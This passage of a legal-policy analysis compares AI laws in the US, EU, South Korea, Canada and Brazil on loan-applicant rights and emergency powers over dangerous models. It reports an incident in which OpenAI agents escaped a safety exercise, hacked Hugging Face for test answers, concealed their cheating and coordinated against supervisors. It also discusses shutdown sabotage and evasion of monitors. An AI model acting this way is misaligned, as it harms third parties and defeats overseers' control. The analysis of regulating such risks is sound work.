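Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too close to allow them and the Secretary puts the reasons in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30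 days to decide and must show "adequate evidence". A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but suing does not suspend the order. Except for constitutional challenges to the law itself, no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows. The company with the pathogen model might therefore have to stop work on it for up to 45 days before a judge could examine the reasons. The Secretary could instead issue a narrower order, such as one that lets employees keep using the model for everything except biology. Disobeying an order can bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring 10 years in prison.

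Under AEGIS, an independent evaluator would report the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would take its evidence to the same Washington court, where a judge would decide whether to stop the release, according to Tom's Hardware's account of reporting by Politico. Requiring a ruling first gives the developer more protection, but the model stays available while the court deliberates. Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose report The Business Times ran as *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that companies would also have to test their models, publish the findings and routinely admit evaluators.

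Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security issues an order first, and the developer then has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, and the developer's only remaining option is a federal appeals court.

The powers in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not depend on an emergency. The bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until the new department had staff and safety rules, and would then require federal approval before any release. Scripps News reports that developers would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated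 Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, said the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. The Democratic majorities of January 2027 may improve those odds a little, but the president would still have to sign the bill.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

The breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is the best available test of these texts. Over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. At least some of the models were unreleased. The accounts describe no deaths, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI's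 most advanced models probably exceed 10^26 operations, so the compute thresholds would presumably have covered them.

California's SB 53 was already in force. It counts a loss of control, the most natural description of what happened, as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so this incident did not qualify on that ground. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's exercise apparently wasn't designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the company may have owed the state a report within 15 days. California officials could not have stopped the models. New York's act had not yet taken effect, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away.

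The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, while California's law counts it only if it causes injury. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report within 72 hours. But that period starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. These agents were hiding what they did, so the report could have arrived long after the attack.

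The Secretary of Commerce could then have considered an emergency order. The power covers development and internal use, so it would have applied even to the models that were unreleased. It is harder to say whether the risk was catastrophic. The Secretary might have reasoned that agents able to break into one company without supervision could break into a hospital network next. OpenAI might have replied that the agents had broken in to get test answers and had no reason to attack a hospital. An order would have come too late to stop the breach, but it might have prevented a second one.

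AEGIS would probably have had little effect. Its list includes both cyberattacks and loss of control, but the evaluator would have had to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Even then, according to press reports on the draft, the judge's order would concern a model's release, and the danger here came from models OpenAI was still testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act came only days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but it may not cover this incident. The bill covers concealment from a monitoring system and the pursuit of a goal that the developer didn't intend, and neither requires any minimum damage. However, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the bill therefore required no report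 and permitted no order. The government could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents left it when they attacked a real company. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

The bill's $500 million revenue test leaves another gap. It counts only revenue from "such technology", and an unreleased model has no revenue, so the bill would not cover the model's operator unless "such technology" means a company's whole family of models. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the text fits the incident so poorly.

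Of the proposals, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might have prevented the attack. If its pause had been in force, OpenAI could not have continued developing its most advanced models, and the exercise might never have taken place. After the pause, the new department would have supervised the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. But the pause would also have stopped the development of every comparable model that attacked nobody.

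### When imminence comes too late

Most of the bills would have applied to OpenAI only after the breach, if at all. Emergency powers are usually designed for dangers that become visible some time before the harm, as when a river rises before it floods a town. AI risks may not follow this pattern. The pathogen model might be used safely for a year before a customer who wants a weapon uses it. The threat becomes imminent when he starts work on the weapon, but by then he may already have the instructions, and officials may not know about him.

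The problem is worse if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but the orders can't retrieve copies from thousands of strangers' computers. For such a model, an order is useful only before publication, when there is no sign of an attack.

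The FRONTIER Act's drafters may have anticipated this problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present, not the disaster. The pathogen model would then qualify on the day its test results came back. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, since every risk that exists is present. A court could accept either reading, and its choice would determine whether the Secretary has a narrow emergency power or something close to a general power to license frontier models.

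The looser reading allows earlier action, but on weaker evidence. Suppose 1 frontier model in 100 is dangerous in the way the tests are meant to detect, and the tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, they flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. An official who blocks every flagged model will be wrong roughly five times out of six. If she waits for stronger evidence, she will block fewer harmless models, but she may fail to block one of the nine dangerous models that were flagged.

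Ordering delays can be the better policy even if five orders in six are mistaken, as long as a mistaken order costs little compared with a disaster. If a 45-day delay costs a company $200 million, a disaster would cost $10 billion, and only a quarter of the dangerous models would cause one, each order prevents about $400 million of expected damage, twice what it costs. The argument weakens as orders get longer, and it fails if competitors abroad release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. It gives some support to the FRONTIER Act's approach of allowing a 45-day order on a preliminary judgement but requiring a full finding for anything longer.

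The calculation also assumes that officials use the power in good faith, which developers may doubt after an episode in 2026. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to comply. The stated fear was that the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, an ability EFF considered hardly new for a language model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had acted "without any public explanation". No catastrophic-risk statute was involved, so a government can halt a model without one, perhaps with fewer constraints.

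The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and to send every order to Congress within three days. It would also bar anyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could avoid this procedure by giving another reason for restricting a model, such as espionage, and the Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders.

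The AI Kill Switch Act's list of conduct partly solves this problem. Investigators can often establish from a company's records whether a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down or altered its own safety restrictions. Such conduct may occur well before any disaster, and an official who relies on it has less room for speculation or favouritism than one who must predict a catastrophe. A trigger based on conduct works much better for a loss of control than for the pathogen model, which would do exactly what its user asked. It also depends on somebody noticing the conduct, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to conceal.

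## The EU AI Act: one law with both aims

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attempts both to give a refused loan applicant a right and to let an official halt a dangerous model, which none of the American statutes compared above does. It has one tier of rules for particular uses of AI and another for the most capable general-purpose models. A product can fall under both, for example when a bank scores applicants with a system built on a frontier model.

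### What the Act gives a refused applicant

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. The original eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, include inferring employees' emotions at work and indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Some bans have exceptions. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

Article 6 creates a category of high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they take precautions. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, including education, hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must assess the system's risks, examine its data for bias and design it so that a person can oversee it. A provider can avoid these duties by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it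 only sorts files. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the agency that confused our loan applicant with a previous occupant of her flat could not exempt its scoring software.

Under Article 26, the bank itself must tell her that it is using a high-risk system on her, even if the system only helps a person decide. Under Article 27, the bank must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, describing who could be harmed and what it will do if they are. Only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that assess people's credit or price their life and health insurance have to do this assessment, so most private companies are exempt, including most employers that buy hiring software.

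Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that the bank takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so the applicant keeps this right even if a human reviewer approves every score. This coverage is broader than that of Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. An applicant whom software refused automatically would therefore rely on the GDPR, while one refused by a bank employee on the basis of the system's output would rely on the AI Act.

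The Act is weaker on enforcement. Under Article 85, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to decide the case or give the applicant anything. The European Parliament had wanted to let complainants take an authority to court, but the final text left this out. The Act doesn't provide compensation either. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Our applicant can still ask a national court to enforce Article 86, since an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. What the court can award her will depend largely on national law.

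Public bodies can do more than she can. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority can take a high-risk system off the market if the provider persistently fails to fix formal defects, such as a missing registration. Equality bodies can also obtain the documents the Act requires companies to keep. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, they request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. An equality body could therefore look across a bank's refusals for a pattern that no single applicant could detect.

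### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

The Act's rules on catastrophic risk depend on the term "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Unlike California's definition, it has no casualty figure and doesn't require a single incident, so ten small attacks on hospitals could count together. It is also much vaguer, and it includes harms to rights that few people would call catastrophic.

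Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and can amend the threshold. These powers make the EU Act better suited than the FRONTIER Act to dealing with small, dangerous models, although someone must first notice that a small model is dangerous.

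*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) criticised the threshold as too high and objected to the Act's exceptions for open-source and military AI. The open-source exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which weakens that objection. The military exclusion is a real gap in a law on catastrophic risk, but the EU has little authority over its members' defence.

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission explains that the rules apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, so they cover foreign companies too.

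Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the condition of serious concern applies only to the milder measure, risk reduction. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for it.

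A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this waiting period in urgent cases. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the challenge does not by itself suspend it. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The AI Act has no daily penalty for disobeying an order about a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow $10 million a day.

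| | Rules on uses | Rules on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| What the law looks at | The purpose of a system, such as scoring applicants | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Developers |
| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Strongest order | Withdrawal or recall of the system | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
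| Highest fine | 7% of turnover or €35 million for a banned practice; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| When they apply | Original bans from February 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

The power has a large gap before release, because only a model already on the market can be withdrawn or recalled. The company in the earlier example, whose unreleased model could guide someone through making a pathogen, could keep using the model internally. Article 93, unlike the FRONTIER Act, contains no express power to stop it.

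### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no such powers, because it classified systems by their intended purpose. This made sense for exam-marking software but not for a large language model, which one customer might use to write advertisements and another to rank job applicants. Under the proposal, the heavier duties would have fallen on the company that turned the model into a hiring tool. That company might know little about the model's training data and be unable to change the model.

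The Council and the Parliament proposed different ways to close the gap. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It would have extended adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk areas. The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 would have required developers of "foundation models", whatever the models' use, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

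Campaigners on both present harms and catastrophic risks wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns mainly about extreme risks, pressed for this in 2022. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on workers and the public, published a statement making the same demand. Its signatories included some of the best-known critics of the focus on extinction. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

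The most serious opposition came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI and feared that binding rules on models would hold back European companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the models out of the act. For several weeks the dispute threatened the whole law, including the protections for job and loan applicants, on which the two sides were much closer.

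The deal of 9 December 2023 placed light documentation duties on most general-purpose models and heavier duties on those with systemic risk. It kept codes as a way for developers to show that they were meeting binding duties. The Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The late addition of rules on general-purpose models explains much of the Act's structure. Legislators gave these models their own chapter and supervisor and left the rules on uses largely intact, so the two halves can work or fail independently.

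### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act's two halves overlap in the definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. This overlap caused a dispute in 2025. The Commission had appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that developers could follow to meet their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but the drafters had to decide which systemic risks every signatory must assess.

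Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six, and one was large-scale discrimination. The second, in December, kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, only four compulsory risks remained:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

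Discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for developers to consider, which they could decide not to assess further.

Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the draft made protecting fundamental rights optional. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that a code was narrowing the definition of systemic risk that elected legislators had agreed on. They had a good textual argument, because the definition mentions fundamental rights and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of how a model can create systemic risk.

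The drafters based their case on another part of the definition, which requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A model that can design a pathogen is dangerous because it is unusually capable, but even a crude formula from the 1990s can discriminate against loan applicants. If a weaker model would do the same harm, the harm is arguably not specific to the strongest models' capabilities. Other EU laws also cover discrimination, while very few cover a model that evades its developer's control.

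The critics could answer that a frontier model can spread discrimination more widely, even if the discrimination is of the same kind. Suppose 3,000 employers rank job applications with products built on the same model, and the model gives lower scores to people who attended schools in one region. An applicant rejected by one biased manager can apply elsewhere, but here every employer's software would mark her down for the same reason. The developer is also better placed than the employers to find the bias.

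The final Code of July 2025 was a partial compromise. It kept the four compulsory risks but required signatories to search for others in five areas, including fundamental rights. A developer must always assess whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but it assesses discrimination in depth only if it first concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of that model. The AI Office can disagree with that conclusion, because the Code doesn't amend the Act. The preamble to the Omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

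The two aims competed only where the Act made them share a single term and a short list. Article 5 and Annex III protect people from discrimination without reference to systemic risk, which made the drafters' choice easier to defend in 2025. Employers who used a frontier model to rank applicants were due to come under the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the EU postponed those rules.

### Two timetables after the Omnibus

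Under the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. These dates could be read as some support for the suspicion that the EU cares more about rogue models than about refused applicants.

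According to the preamble, legislators postponed the high-risk rules because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than expected. These problems affected the rules on models less, because model developers had a finished Code to follow and a single office in Brussels supervised them. Nothing in the text suggests that legislators postponed the high-risk rules to free money or staff for frontier models, and two separate statutes could have ended up with the same dates.

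However, the reasons for the delay fit some duties better than others. A company may need a technical standard to know how accurate its software must be, but it doesn't need one to tell a woman that software helped to refuse her loan. The duty to notify her is in the same part of the Act as the technical duties, and the legislators postponed that whole part. They could have let the notice rule start in 2026 by adding a short provision to bring the list of covered systems into effect. Delaying the rule set back people's rights, and the lack of standards does not explain that delay.

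It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus didn't amend the article, so on its face the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. Until a court decides, she would be safer relying on the GDPR if she can.

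For many people the delay will last longer than 16 months, because the Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 can therefore keep using it outside the high-risk rules for years if the design stays the same. The provider can also keep selling the same model to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but private lenders have no such deadline.

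The same amending law also strengthened protection against one present harm by adding two bans to Article 5. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks either ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law's adoption. Legislators could act quickly on a present harm when the rule was a ban that needed few technical standards.

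The Omnibus is therefore stronger evidence that the law's two halves can run on separate timetables than that legislators sacrificed one for the other. But once the frontier rules can start on their own, people who want them in force have less reason to resist a delay to the rules on hiring and credit.

### Product-safety law and fundamental rights

The high-risk rules were late partly because the EU modelled the AI Act on its product-safety law. Under that law, legislators set general requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and manufacturers check their products against these before selling them. The AI Act applies this method to software that can harm people's rights as well as their bodies.

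The choice was partly constitutional, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. The text of the Act on Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union: Article 16, which concerns personal data, and Article 114, which allows common rules for the internal market and is the usual basis for product-safety laws.

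Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that this combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. They organise their critique around three themes from the study of law and technology. The first is the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The second is the "regulatory lens", meaning that lawmakers who treat AI as a product will see the problems that products usually cause and may overlook others. The third is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep familiar methods even when they take on a new task.

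The difficulty is clearest in measurement. An inspector can measure how much lead a toy contains and compare it with a legal limit. Human rights are very hard to quantify, as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out, and the Act contains almost no numerical criteria of this kind. Safety engineers often multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, but this gives an average, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a scoring system wrongly refuses 10% of applicants from a group that makes up 2% of the total, and 1% of everyone else. Its overall rate of wrongful refusals is only 1.18%, which might look acceptable, but members of the group are ten times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly refused.

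A standard could require separate rates for each group, which would expose this problem. But someone would still have to decide how large a difference is tolerable and which groups to compare. These are political and legal questions, and private standards bodies, in which engineers and companies have a large role, may end up answering them under the Act.

Defenders of the Act have a reasonable reply. Marušić argues in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the EU now uses Article 114 to write public interests, particularly fundamental rights, into the market's rules, as well as to remove barriers to trade. The Act also isn't purely a product law. It contains bans, rights assessments and a right to an explanation, and it leaves the GDPR and discrimination law in place. Checking AI systems before sale can also help people who would never discover that they had a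 claim.

This reply shows that the EU may protect rights through market law, but not that the method works. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes managing risks to fundamental rights as immature compared with managing risks to health and safety, and calls for regulators to learn quickly from experience. That is a good reason to start the high-risk rules early and correct them, but the postponement has delayed much of that experience.

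The critique is less relevant to whether one statute can combine both aims. If the EU had passed a separate act on high-risk decisions under Article 114, it would probably have used the same standards and met the same difficulties. The product approach suits parts of the Act's rules for frontier models quite well, because a model has an identifiable maker who can test it before sale and withdraw it afterwards. It suits internal use badly, and the Act's first serious enforcement problem concerned models that were still in testing.

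### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Days earlier, the Omnibus had expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can receive complaints about these systems and inspect company premises. The amended Act promises it "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

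On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By the autumn it was asking about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests, including the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both signed the Code, about their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of how people use their models.

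Some lawyers doubted that the Act applied, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during tests unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act's text only modestly supports this reading. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a company's servers is acting in the real world, but its developer didn't plan a real-world test or supply the model to anyone. If the courts reject the official's reading, the Commission will have to wait until a dangerous model is on sale before it can act.

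On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them had happened in Europe. In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This weakens the Act's reporting duty, as it would the FRONTIER Act's. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and investigations as a possible next one, so Punto Informatico's word "indagine" (investigation) probably overstated how far the Commission had gone.

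Enforcement against present harms had barely begun. When the ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, the Commission said victims could complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer that refuses to recall a dangerous model. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, because the companies that distribute such apps often don't make them.

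## Single-law attempts in South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom

Outside the EU, South Korea has a single AI law in force, Canada's bill died in Parliament, and Brazil's has passed the Senate. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked for a broad AI act from a government that had promised something much smaller. The two tests for each text are whether the woman who was refused a loan because of someone else's debts could enforce a right under it, and whether an official could use it to stop the company whose model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

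### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry. Its main protections apply to "high-impact" systems, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. A company that develops or supplies one must manage the system's risks, prepare to explain its results, arrange human oversight and keep records.

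The act also provides that people whom AI significantly affects should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. This gives our loan applicant limited help, because the duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. A bank that buys scoring software for its own use may be only a "user" under the act, and users have no duties to the people they assess. Minbyun, an association of Korean human rights lawyers, raised this objection when the act took effect. The software's maker does have duties, but the applicant never dealt with it, and the act gives her no procedure for claiming an explanation.

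Human involvement may also exempt a system from the high-impact rules. At the launch, officials suggested that fully self-driving vehicles were the only clear example of a high-impact system then in use, because a person still made the final decision in most other fields. By that reasoning, a reviewer who approves every score could keep the bank's software out of the high-impact category.

The applicant would do better under South Korea's credit information law, a separate statute that predates the AI Basic Act. It lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment, have wrong data corrected and request a new assessment.

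The act requires developers of the most capable models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as California's, but also requires that the model use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Officials acknowledged in January 2026 that no model in the world yet met all three conditions.

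If a model qualifies, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. It can issue an order only if the company has breached the act, so a developer that had assessed its pathogen model properly and filed its report could argue that there was nothing to correct. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in every half a minute or so.

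The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Under that plan, no company could be fined before late January 2027. The act's first year therefore shows that a legislature can pass a single statute quite quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether this statute protects people.

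### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which proposed much stronger penalties and a real power to halt a system. AIDA was one part of Bill C-27. The rest of the bill would have replaced the privacy law for private businesses and set up a tribunal for privacy cases.

AIDA would have applied to AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, but not to federal government departments. Businesses responsible for high-impact systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and of biased results, and notify the minister of material harm. The minister could also have ordered them to stop using or offering such a system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it posed "a serious risk of imminent harm". The government proposed this power, which had no casualty threshold,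 five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AIDA's weakness was that it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Parliament would have been approving an emergency power without knowing which systems it covered. The bill defined harm as harm to individuals, which would have included deaths from a pathogen, but it was much less suited to dealing with damage to elections or public institutions.

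AIDA, the part of Bill C-27 that would have regulated the software, gave our applicant no claim against the bank. The bill's privacy part would have let her ask for an explanation of an automated decision and, in some cases, sue for damages after a finding against the bank.

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a long set of amendments. They listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and decisions about services to individuals. They would also have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks before release. The committee had already begun hearing witnesses, many of whom had prepared to discuss the unamended bill.

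Besides the late changes, critics objected to how little the government had consulted the public before introducing AIDA, and to placing the official who would enforce it in the department that promoted the AI industry. Civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again, while some technology companies complained that its definitions were too vague. Others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, urged Parliament to pass a law quickly.

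The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and the government bills still before the Commons. This was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but the bill had by then been before Parliament for more than two and a half years without passing.

The bill's breadth explains some of the delay. The committee began considering it clause by clause in spring 2024, starting with the privacy part, but got stuck in a dispute over the privacy tribunal and never reached AIDA's clauses. A separate AI bill would have avoided that dispute, although it would still have faced complaints about vague drafting and weak consultation. There is little evidence that AIDA failed because it combined present harms with risks from general-purpose models. Combining it with privacy reform hurt it, as did a text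 so incomplete that the minister had to fill in its central definition 17 months later.

### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

Brazil's bill contains the clearest rights of the three. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, after a commission of jurists prepared a draft, and the Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024.

Under the Senate's text, anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know they are dealing with one, to privacy, and to have unlawful bias corrected. If a high-risk system produces a decision with significant legal effects, the person can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. People can enforce these rights before the authorities or in court, individually or as a group. A judge can shift the burden of proof to the company when the victim would struggle to meet it.

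If our applicant lived in Brazil and her lender's software counted as high-risk, she would have nearly all six parts of an enforceable right. An organisation acting for 5,000 refused applicants could also ask a court to compare refusal rates across groups.

The bill covers the most capable models under the concept of systemic risk, as the EU does, but it defines that risk mainly by significant effects on individual and social rights and sets no compute threshold. Developers of general-purpose systems with systemic risk would have to test them and reduce foreseeable risks before release, including risks to the environment and democracy.

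Regulators could fine a company up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach, or 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. They could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system. They might therefore be able to stop work on the pathogen model before its release, though mainly as a punishment for breaking the law. This power is less suitable as an emergency order against a developer that has complied with every duty so far.

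The breadth of Brazil's bill made it harder to pass in the Senate. To win enough support, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. They kept a chapter, opposed by technology companies, that would make AI companies pay for copyrighted works used in training. The Chamber of Deputies sent the bill to a special committee in 2025, where it remained at the end of that year. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill must go back to the Senate.

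### Britain's plan for a narrow bill

Britain's Labour Party took the opposite approach when it won power in July 2024. It had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and planned to leave most uses of AI to existing law and regulators. A bill that bound perhaps ten companies would be short, would spare nearly every British business, and could build on the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

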